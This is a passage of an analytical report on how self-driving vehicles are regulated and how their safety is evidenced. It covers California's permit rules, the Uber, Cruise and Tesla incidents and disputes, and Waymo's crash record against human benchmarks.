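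None of the seven changes is a software update or retraining. A company must apply to the department to run its cars an hour later in the evening, but not to replace the learned policy that drives them all.

Both articles contain other rules about software, though none requires approval of an update:

- When applying for a testing permit, a company must state the software version in each vehicle. California DMV accepts that versions change regularly and calls this "only as a marker in time", though it can help the department look for regressions after an incident.
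- For deployment, the company must promise to provide updates at least annually or as necessary to improve safety, and whenever a change in traffic law requires one.
- Privately owned vehicles may not drive themselves until they have the available updates. The company must validate each update fully before releasing it, but it does this itself.
- The department can immediately suspend a company for deploying vehicles with autonomous functions that its application did not disclose. This might cover an update that added a new ability, but probably not one that changed how well the vehicle performed an existing task.

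The department can also suspend a deployment permit if a company fails to report certain changes within ten business days, but the section that lists those changes covers contact details and the seven changes above. Companies must renew testing permits every two years, with a new description of the safety case. Deployment permits have no expiry date, so a deployed fleet could receive many new versions of its software without a scheduled review by the department.

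A reasonable argument for leaving updates out is that companies release them often and some correct dangerous faults, so a long approval process could keep cars with a known fault on the road. The mileage need not delay a large company much, since 100 test cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover 25,000 miles in two and a half days. But those miles would reveal only common new faults, so a rule for major retraining would probably also need other evidence, such as results from repeating the tests that supported the original safety case.

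### Smaller fleets, shorter hours and the return of the safety driver

The rules let the department restrict a permit holder's operations without suspending the permit. It can limit fleet size, locations and weather conditions, exclude types of road, shorten the hours of operation, and require a safety driver or support staff in the vehicle.

These restrictions let the department match its response to the fault. If cars fail only in fog, it can ban them from driving in fog and leave the rest of the service running. That may make the department more willing to act on early or uncertain evidence, because a mistaken restriction would do less harm. But narrow restrictions work only if someone knows which conditions cause the failure. When the cause is unknown, a smaller fleet or the return of safety drivers is better, because both reduce the harm from all kinds of faults.

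The department normally gives 15 days' notice before suspending or revoking a testing permit, and 30 days' notice before suspending, revoking or restricting a deployment permit. It can act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. It can also immediately suspend deployed vehicles whose automated driving system is under an open federal recall. The department can still impose a full suspension, as it did with Cruise (see the next section).

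To get a restriction lifted, the company must send the department data describing how it has dealt with the problem. The department must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. The rules set no minimum mileage, so a company returning after a failure may have to drive less than one that wants to add a new area. That may be sensible when the problem was a broken sensor that engineers can replace and test. It is harder to justify when the company has retrained a learned policy, because retraining may have changed the policy's behaviour in other situations.

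### How the rules changed in response to objections

The department published its proposal in April 2025 and held a public hearing in San Francisco that June. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025) lists vehicle and technology manufacturers, privacy and consumer advocates, and local transport agencies among those present. The department then revised the text twice. Several revisions reduced what companies must report to it between applications.

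| Proposal in 2025 | Objection or concern | Adopted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Send a revised safety case within ten business days of a material change | "Material" was unclear, and reporting every change could be a burden | Describe the safety case when applying, or when the department asks |
| Renew testing permits every year | Commenters wanted to keep the longer term | Renew every two years |
| Apply for an eighth kind of change to a deployment permit | It could delay useful changes, including quick software updates | No application needed for that change |
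| Answer requests for information by fixed deadlines | Companies might not have time to investigate fully | Make a good-faith effort to answer within a reasonable time |
| List every route that a driverless truck will use | The list would be hard to maintain as fleets grew | No list of routes in the application |

The first of these revisions matters most for learned policies. If companies had been required to report material changes, the department could have learned of a major retraining before anything went wrong. The adopted rules instead rely on the department to ask. Companies fairly objected to the word "material", but the department could have defined it, for instance as any update that replaces the learned policy or changes its performance in the company's own tests by a stated amount.

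The California DMV says the third revision was meant to avoid delays, for example when a company needs to quickly release an update that helps emergency crews disengage the automated system. This is a good reason to exempt that kind of update, but a weaker one for having no process for larger updates. The department says it can still examine larger updates by requesting information or when a company next applies for a material change, such as a new area.

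Trucking companies objected to a ban on driverless trucks on local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less. The department kept the ban because such roads often run through residential neighbourhoods, school zones and dense city centres. It does allow driverless trucks to use these roads on a direct route between places such as depots and warehouses.

The department also barred self-driving trucks from carrying some cargoes, including oversize loads, bulk liquids in tankers and hazardous materials that require a warning placard. In 2025 it described these as initial limits that it might revisit as the technology progressed. The limits are easier to defend than the mileage minimums because they reduce the damage a crash can do, whatever the crash rate is.

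### Limits on fleet size

California does not generally limit how many vehicles a company may run once it has a deployment permit. The safety case may state the expected size of the fleet, and the department can shrink the fleet later. But a company that has just met the minimum may expand quickly. A thousand cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover another 50,000 miles in half a day.

An initial cap on fleet size would give the company more time to correct a fault before it causes further crashes. Suppose each car drives 100 miles a day, a fault causes an injury crash once in a million miles, and engineers need 30 days after the first crash to find and fix the fault. If the fleet keeps running during those 30 days, a thousand cars would average three more such crashes, while 50 cars would average 0.15. But the first crash would take about 200 days, on average, with 50 cars, compared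 with ten days with a thousand. A cap therefore reduces harm but delays the discovery of rare faults, so a regulator has to raise it gradually for the fleet to produce useful evidence.

Federal law also caps some fleets because their vehicles do not meet federal safety standards. Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals, and California requires a federal exemption for any vehicle that does not meet those standards. As of 2025, the usual exemption covered at most 2,500 vehicles a year from each manufacturer. This cap does not rise as a company builds up a good record, and it does little to limit risk early on because a fleet of that size could drive 250,000 miles a day. California would also have fewer ways to demote such a fleet, because a returning safety driver would have no steering wheel.

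Unlike California's rules, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 compares self-driving vehicles with human drivers. It calls for safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The Act does not give a crash rate for careful and competent drivers, and estimating one would be difficult because ordinary crash statistics do not separate their miles from everyone else's.

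## Uber, Cruise and Tesla: failures and disputes over supervision

California's rules depend on safety drivers to prevent crashes during early testing and on companies to report what goes wrong, but neither is always reliable. In 2018 a car that Uber was testing in Arizona killed a pedestrian while its safety driver looked down at a phone. In 2023 Cruise, which already had permission to carry paying passengers in San Francisco without a driver, did not point out the worst part of a crash to California officials. Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis in January 2026, and critics dispute whether the cars were ready.

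### Uber in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo was driving itself along a test route in Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 miles per hour. It hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

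| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the pedestrian | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path; plan to steer around it |
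| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | Safety driver turns the wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. Its sensors had detected her early enough for the car to stop, which would have taken 2.1 seconds of full braking. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber's engineers also had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

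Pedestrians crossing mid-block were not rare. Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for them, and the drivers told investigators that they encountered them. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, which was surely enough to reveal the weakness if engineers had studied how the software handled each such pedestrian. The crash record gave little warning, because in 33 of the 37 crashes and other incidents that Uber's cars had while driving themselves in the 18 months before this crash, another vehicle had hit the Uber car.

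Emergency braking might still have saved the woman, but Uber had restricted one system and disabled another. Its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so when the software detected an emergency, it waited one second to check the hazard or let the safety driver take over. It gave the driver no alert during that second. It could then brake only about three-quarters as hard as the car could on that road. If that wasn't enough to prevent a collision, it would not brake hard just to reduce the impact speed.

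The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse. But the emergency braking was a simple safety layer that did not depend on Uber's software, and Uber had removed it while testing software it expected to fail.

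That left the safety driver, whose phone was streaming a television show. The driver looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On the previous loop, the driver had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. The driver's last glance down before the crash began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and prevent the crash.

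The investigators concluded that the driver's distraction was the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its safety drivers and a lack of measures to keep them attentive. The woman's decision to cross there and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department also contributed.

Uber had cameras pointing at its safety drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked the videos of the driver in the crash, and Uber had given that driver a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars.

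Attention is much easier to measure than crash risk. A driver who looks down for a third of a trip will probably look down during almost any ten-minute clip, so Uber could have found out within days how well its drivers were watching the road.

### Why better systems are harder to supervise

Psychologists call this kind of lapse automation complacency. According to the NTSB, studies in several fields have found that people are worse at noticing an automated system's failures when failures are rare. Improving the system can therefore make its supervisor less likely to notice when it fails.

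Suppose an early version of a self-driving car needs its safety driver to take over once every 10 miles, and a later version once every 1,000 miles. A driver who covers 200 miles a day would take over 20 times a day in the early version but only once every five days in the later one, and might become less attentive as a result. If the driver misses one in 1,000 necessary takeovers with the early version and one in ten with the later one, both versions average one missed takeover every 10,000 miles. People on the road would be no safer, even though the software needs help a hundredth as often. These miss rates are invented, and attention may not fall that far, but a company can't rule it out without measuring attention.

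A supervised record reflects the car and its safety driver together, so a complacent driver also makes it harder to interpret. As the driver pays less attention, the record comes closer to showing how the car would perform alone, but other road users bear the risk.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, turned Volvo's emergency braking back on, and restricted its cars to a one-mile loop and 25 miles per hour. The investigators wrote only that the second person and the monitoring began to address the weaknesses in oversight, which seems right, since both people can become complacent.

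### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, mostly owned by General Motors (GM), had no safety driver in the car who could become complacent. It had run a driverless service in San Francisco since September 2021 and charged for rides since June 2022.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian who had entered a crosswalk against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane, which hit her too. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car then pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

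The engineering firm Exponent traced the dragging to several errors, according to Carrier Management (2024). The car's software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and got the car's own position wrong. Fortune (2024) reports that the software classified the crash as a side collision and so began to pull the car over. Pulling over clears the lane after a minor side collision, but here the car should have stayed where it was. Cruise also had remote staff monitoring crashes. According to the company's notes of later interviews, one of them recalled seeing the car already pulling over, so remote help probably came too late to matter.

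### What Cruise's record could show

The crash caused the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, according to the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The figure is for "total driving", so it may include miles with a safety driver.

Shortly before the crash, Cruise had compared its cars with human drivers. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* reports that ride-hail drivers in San Francisco had 64.9 crashes per million miles, based on 5.6 million miles of recorded driving. Of these, 11.8 per million miles were severe enough to carry a "meaningful risk of injury". Cruise estimated that its own cars had 65% fewer collisions, 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury, and 94% fewer in which they were the main contributor, according to PR Newswire's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco*.

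Cruise had earlier published a safety record for its first million driverless miles. If the percentages refer to those miles, they correspond to about 23 collisions, including three with a meaningful risk of injury and two in which the Cruise car was the main contributor. Even with only three collisions that risked injury, the upper 95% confidence bound is about a third below the human rate. This is fairly good evidence that Cruise's cars had fewer moderately serious collisions than these ride-hail drivers. The 94% figure is weaker evidence, because Cruise assumed that human drivers were the main contributor to half of their crashes.

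None of this could show how a Cruise car would respond to a person trapped underneath it. If the cars had injured no pedestrians in five million miles, they had almost never faced this situation, and the software responded wrongly on what may have been the first occasion. Engineers could have learned more about it from an afternoon of track tests with a dummy under the car.

The crash would hardly have changed the comparison either. It would add one collision to the total, and the Nissan's driver would probably count as the main contributor. The Cruise car alone caused the dragging, but that would not add to any of the three counts.

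### What regulators did not hear

At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, a Cruise director messaged colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before the company met officials later that day, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose investigation report Cruise released.

In those meetings, Cruise's staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but they did not mention the dragging themselves. They planned to let the "video speak for itself" and answer any questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. The California DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, received the full video within hours. Journalists saw only a clip that ended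 before the Cruise car hit the woman.

Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise set out to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. But the firm was working for Cruise and GM, and it interviewed no regulators. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, also points out that the report covers almost none of Cruise's dealings with GM. Messages sent that night support the report's account of what employees knew, which makes that account stronger than its conclusion about their intentions.

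On 24 October 2023 the California DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave no end date. Cruise halted operations. By late January its chief executive had resigned, nine other executives had lost their jobs and the company had laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

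There was a case for suspending the whole driverless fleet, even though the error had happened only once in five million miles. When a company leaves something this serious out of its reports, a regulator that relies on those reports has reason to doubt the rest of the record. A narrower restriction, such as a ban on certain streets, would not have addressed that doubt or a fault that could recur wherever a car hit someone.

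### Tesla removes its monitors

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars, each with an employee, called a safety monitor, in the front seat. It started removing the monitors on 22 January 2026, first in Austin, Texas. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that by December the fleet had more than 1,300 vehicles, most of them in Texas and Florida, where companies face fewer restrictions than in other states. Tesla still can't offer paid driverless rides in California.

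By 22 July, Tesla had reported 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Six weeks later it announced a million (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). On 2 December it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari notes that it was unclear whether these included supervised driving. Until Tesla reports supervised and unsupervised miles separately, nobody can use the latest figure to calculate a driverless crash rate.

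The crash counts come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of Tesla, counts 43 robotaxi crashes from July 2025 to September 2026. Monitors were in the car for 19 of them, two of which caused injuries. The other 24 involved driverless cars, and one put somebody in hospital. The driverless fleet covered nearly two million miles in that time.

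Tesla's phrase "zero notable incidents" is hard to assess because outsiders can't check what counts as notable. Motorhead counts three driverless crashes a month from May to July, so several had probably happened by the time Tesla's head of AI used the phrase, though they may all have been trivial.

The critics' main claim is also doubtful. Motorhead argues that robotaxi crashes have risen faster than mileage, and driverless crashes did jump to nine in August and six in September. But Tesla's announcements suggest that the driverless cars had covered only about half a million miles by the end of July and drove about 1.5 million more in the next two months. On those figures, the rate fell from about 18 crashes per million miles to about 10. Both rates are based on few crashes, so the fall could be due to chance, but the figures show no sign of a rise.

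The injury reports also don't support the claim that Tesla's robotaxis are less safe than human drivers. At the human benchmark used for California's mileage minimums, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, two million miles would bring about 7.5 injury crashes. Tesla reported one, which gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 2.4 per million miles. This is encouraging, but the benchmark comes from other cities, and Tesla may have chosen easier streets and hours. The result also can't be used to reliably estimate the risk of deaths.

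Another dispute concerns remote drivers. According to Motorhead, an employee was driving the car remotely in five of Tesla's crashes, three of them since January 2026. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed by itself. Tesla still reported that its automated system was engaged in all five. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox describes a remote employee driving.

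Remote driving can be a sensible way to rescue a stuck car, but it makes the safety record harder to interpret. A remote driver caused these crashes, so they may not reflect badly on the software. However, the software had already failed to handle most of those situations, and a person remotely drove some of Tesla's "unsupervised" miles. Separate counts of remote takeovers and remotely driven miles would resolve much of this ambiguity.

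### The Cybercab

On 3 September 2026 Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, to its Austin service. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, reported eight crashes in its first two months. Four of the eight happened in driverless service, all at about 5 miles per hour or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two crashes with injuries happened in high-speed tests with a test driver.

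Like Zoox's robotaxis, the Cybercab has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, which makes demotion harder. On the day of the launch, NHTSA opened an inquiry, described in its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), into how Tesla had certified that the vehicle meets federal safety standards. The inquiry covers the vehicle's design and paperwork, not its crash rate.

In October the regulator also began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) cites three videos as evidence and lists no crashes. Three videos can't show how common the behaviour is, but Tesla's own logs could. A company can also look for this kind of fault before anyone is hurt.

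Tesla's robotaxi service is still growing, and the company plans to start Cybercab rides in Miami on 10 December. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's for one week in October, while Waymo was driving seven times as many miles nationally. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, presented the Austin result as a victory.

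### Would a longer probation have helped?

More supervised miles would probably not have prevented the Tempe crash. Uber's cars had already driven the route 50,000 times, and a longer trial with one unchecked driver per car would have given the drivers more time to become complacent. Uber needed better supervision and a working safety layer.

Cruise would have had to drive an impractical number of miles to find the fault on the road. If its cars injured a pedestrian about once in five million miles, it would have had to drive about 15 million to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such crash. Finding the fault would have taken even more driving, because most pedestrians who are hit do not end up under the car. Staged tests were the realistic way to find it. More driving would not have corrected the way Cruise dealt with regulators.

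Whether Tesla was right to promote its cars to driving without monitors in January 2026 depends on how they had performed by then, which the public figures don't show. The cars had 19 crashes with monitors, but the crash rate can't be calculated without the number of monitored miles, and the count leaves out crashes that monitors prevented. The good injury record since then can't have been the reason for the promotion. Tesla could settle much of the argument by publishing the monitored miles, the number of times monitors stepped in, and the criterion the cars had to meet for promotion.

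## Waymo's driverless record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, reports its driverless miles separately, unlike Tesla. Its latest release, announced on 24 September 2026, covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's safety data page compares crashes on those miles, regardless of who was at fault, with a human benchmark.

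| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer | 77% to 85% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% fewer |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's percentages. The intervals account for random variation in the number of Waymo crashes but not for errors in the benchmark, which could be larger.

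### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where its cars operate. It keeps only the data for passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, and leaves out freeways. It then makes two corrections.

The first correction is for crashes that nobody reports to the police. By a federal estimate, these make up 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the recorded injury rate for human drivers by almost half. It doesn't correct the rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

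The second correction is for location. Ride-hailing trips cluster in dense districts, where people crash more often. Waymo divides each area into cells of about half a square mile and weights the human crash rates by how much its cars drive in each cell. According to the company's release notes (Waymo, 2025), this correction changed the injury benchmark by 29% when Waymo introduced it in October 2024.

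The result is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, the human benchmark used earlier for California's mileage minimums and Tesla's robotaxis. It is an average weighted by where Waymo drives, and city rates range from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. To show that it matches human drivers in Phoenix, a company that tested only there would need about twice as many miles without an injury crash as the average implies.

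The benchmark counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A Waymo car that hits another vehicle after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as bad against a benchmark of crashes per mile.

Without the two corrections, the benchmark would be about 2 injury crashes per million miles, still three times Waymo's rate of 0.67. Time of day also affects the comparison, because people crash more often late at night, when Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues adjusted for both time and place over 127 million miles. They report 82% fewer injury crashes, with a confidence interval from 77% to 88%.

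It is harder to say whether the average driver is the right comparison. The age of people's cars seems to explain little of the gap between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Waymo says it can't calculate a similar crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

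The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars and human drivers in July 2026. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes serious enough for a police report per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Webull reports that Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own estimate.

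This is good support for Waymo's analysis, but not entirely independent of it. The lead researcher, Eric Teoh, had earlier helped Waymo's staff write a checklist for such studies. The mileage data also came from Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles.

### Did the early record predict the later one?

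In its first million driverless miles, Waymo's fleet had two collisions of the kind people would normally report to the police, according to Waymo (2023). At the human rate IIHS calculated, a fleet would have a 23% chance of two or fewer such collisions over that distance, so the first million miles showed little about whether Waymo's fleet was safer than human drivers.

*Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, reports that the fleet had driven 7.1 million miles by October 2023, with 0.41 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 2.80. That is about three crashes, compared with 20 expected at the benchmark rate. The estimated reduction was 85%, with a confidence interval of roughly 56% to 97%. The latest figure, 82%, is well within that range.

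| Driverless miles | Data through | Serious injury or death | Airbag deployment | Any injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | October 2023 | – | – | 85% fewer |
| 22 million | June 2024 | – | 84% fewer | 73% fewer |
| 56.7 million | January 2025 | 85% fewer | – | – |
| 170 million | December 2025 | 92% fewer | 83% fewer | 82% fewer |
| 220 million | March 2026 | 94% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |
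| 271 million | June 2026 | 95% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |

The second row comes from Autonomous Vehicle International and predates the correction for location, which probably explains much of the dip to 73%. The third comes from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo published the figures for 170 million miles in March (Waymo, 2026) and announced those for 220 million in June (Waymo, 2026).

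Each row includes the miles in the rows above it, so the last three were bound to look alike. A fairer test uses only new miles. Between the end of March and the end of June 2026, the fleet drove about 50 million miles and had about 28 injury crashes, again about 83% fewer than the roughly 160 predicted by the benchmark.

The early record predicted Waymo's own crash rate less accurately, as the rate rose from 0.41 to 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The percentage reduction barely changed because the benchmark also rose, partly through the correction for location and partly because the mix of cities changed. The current rate is 76% below the old benchmark of 2.80. Three crashes were too few to rule out a true rate of 0.67 in 2023, but anyone planning on 0.41 would have expected too few injuries.

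Serious injuries took much longer to measure. The estimate at 56.7 million miles implies about two serious-injury crashes, compared with about 13 predicted by the benchmark, and the confidence interval is roughly 46% to 98% fewer. The fleet had only one more in the next 215 million miles. With only three crashes, the lower rate in those later miles could be chance.

It could also partly reflect how Waymo counts crashes. Waymo includes a crash in this category only if a police report describes an injury as incapacitating or fatal, so it leaves out crashes whose reports it hasn't been able to obtain. In the federal data, companies state the severity themselves. Those data list four Waymo crashes with serious injuries between June 2025 and July 2026, according to a law firm's article, *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026). Even if Waymo's count missed all four, adding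 them would bring the total to seven, which is 88% fewer than the benchmark predicts.

The reductions for each type of crash changed little as mileage grew. At 56.7 million miles, there were 96% fewer crashes at intersections, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists. At 271 million miles, injury crashes were down 96% at intersections, 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists.

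Waymo's record does not show whether one fixed system stayed equally safe, because the company added Austin and Atlanta, changed its software many times and introduced new hardware. Waymo says it pools the versions because separating them would leave too few crashes in each group. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the fleet's effect on public safety, but a dangerous version that drove only a few million miles could go unnoticed in the total.

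### Comparison with RAND's 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock at RAND calculated that a self-driving system would need to drive 275 million miles to show that its death rate matches that of human drivers. Waymo's total is about 1% short of that. The calculation assumes that the system doesn't change and that there are no deaths, but Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes by June 2026 and were in a third in August.

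- In San Francisco on 19 January 2025, a Waymo car was one of several vehicles in a collision that NBC Bay Area called the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. Early reports did not blame the Waymo.
- In Tempe on 14 September 2025, a motorcycle hit the rear corner of a Waymo that had slowed to 8 miles per hour to turn right, according to Waymo's report. A second vehicle then struck the rider. Police later identified its driver in connection with a hit-and-run charge, but that charge doesn't explain the first impact.
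- In Dallas on 7 August 2026, a car hit a man and threw him into the path of a Waymo in the opposite lane, police told CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo reported that its empty car had slowed to about 5 miles per hour.

Reyes concludes that the records don't establish that a Waymo car caused any of these deaths. They don't rule it out either, because the accounts are preliminary or come from Waymo.

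At the rate RAND used, human drivers would average about three deaths in 271 million miles. If the first two crashes killed one person each, the 95% confidence bound is 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate. With two deaths, the fleet would need about 578 million miles to support RAND's claim, and with three, about 710 million. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo because RAND's rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash. Leaving out crashes that other drivers started would unfairly favor Waymo, unless the human rate left them out too.

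Waymo's serious-injury category includes deaths, so the first two deaths probably account for two of its three crashes. If so, other drivers may have played a large part in most of the fleet's worst crashes.

Waymo says its cars haven't driven far enough to show that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers, and points to simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the simulations started from situations that human drivers had created, so they can't show fatal mistakes that only the software would make.

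At its pace in spring 2026, the fleet would need about 16 months to drive 275 million miles with unchanged software.

### How Waymo decides that its cars are ready

Waymo says it uses its crash record to check its readiness process, not to decide whether a system is ready for release. Before releasing new software or hardware, it tests the vehicle's design, its driving and the company's operations against acceptance criteria. The goal is an "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo then uses a safety case to argue that the process is sound.

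One of the driving tests compares the software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is already looking at the hazard, to see how well each avoids collisions. That is a stricter standard than the average driver, and Waymo can apply it in simulation without waiting for crashes.

The company also introduces changes in stages on the road:

| What is new | Stages |
|---|---|
| A vehicle, such as the Hyundai IONIQ 5 | Drives itself with a specialist on board before any driverless operation |
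| A city, such as Denver or San Diego | Driverless rides for employees, then for the public |
| Freeways, as in Dallas | Driverless testing, then public rides |

In Houston and Dallas, Waymo admitted riders from a waiting list in February 2026 and opened the service to everyone in August. Its announcements include no mileage or crash-rate threshold for ending a stage. Carrying employees before the public protects paying passengers from early faults, but it does not protect pedestrians or other drivers.

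Waymo can't build a crash record in each new city before operating there without a driver. Where the human rate is as low as in Phoenix, the fleet would have to drive about 1.5 million miles without an injury crash just to support a claim that it matches human drivers. Waymo has to rely on what it learned elsewhere, and so far that seems to carry over fairly well. Its rate is between 0.52 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles in all five areas, although the human rate varies more than threefold among them. In Atlanta, the newest area in the data, Waymo's rate is 0.81.

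The serious-injury figures for new cities are much weaker evidence. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta than the benchmark, but only about two would have been expected at the benchmark rate, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having none.

Waymo's driverless record may carry over less well to new weather than to new locations. Waymo acknowledges that the cities in its data get no appreciable snow. In July 2026 it announced that it was preparing for driverless operation in Denver, which gets plenty of snow.

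### School buses and the child in Santa Monica

A driver who illegally passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, so the mistake doesn't appear in a crash rate. In autumn 2025, Austin's school district reported that Waymo's cars had done this at least 19 times since the school year began. NHTSA opened an investigation that October after a similar incident in Atlanta. Waymo updated its software in November, but the district recorded more violations afterwards.

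In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles over the problem. A recall of self-driving cars can consist of only a software update. The NTSB began an investigation in January 2026. Hawkins (2026) writes in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* that software fixes have not always resolved problems with Waymo's cars.

Austin has the lowest injury crash rate of Waymo's five areas, 84% below the human benchmark there, and no serious-injury crashes. But the district's reports show that a fleet with an excellent crash record can still repeatedly break a rule that protects children. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and a fair comparison with Waymo would require knowing how many stopped buses each encountered.

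More miles might not have exposed the fault sooner, because cars meet few school buses during the summer holidays. A staged test would have been quicker. If the software wrongly passed one stopped bus in ten, thirty trials with a borrowed bus would have had a 96% chance of exposing the fault at least once. Repeating those trials after each update would also have helped Waymo judge whether its repair had worked.

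On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked car and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before impact, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. NHTSA opened an investigation.

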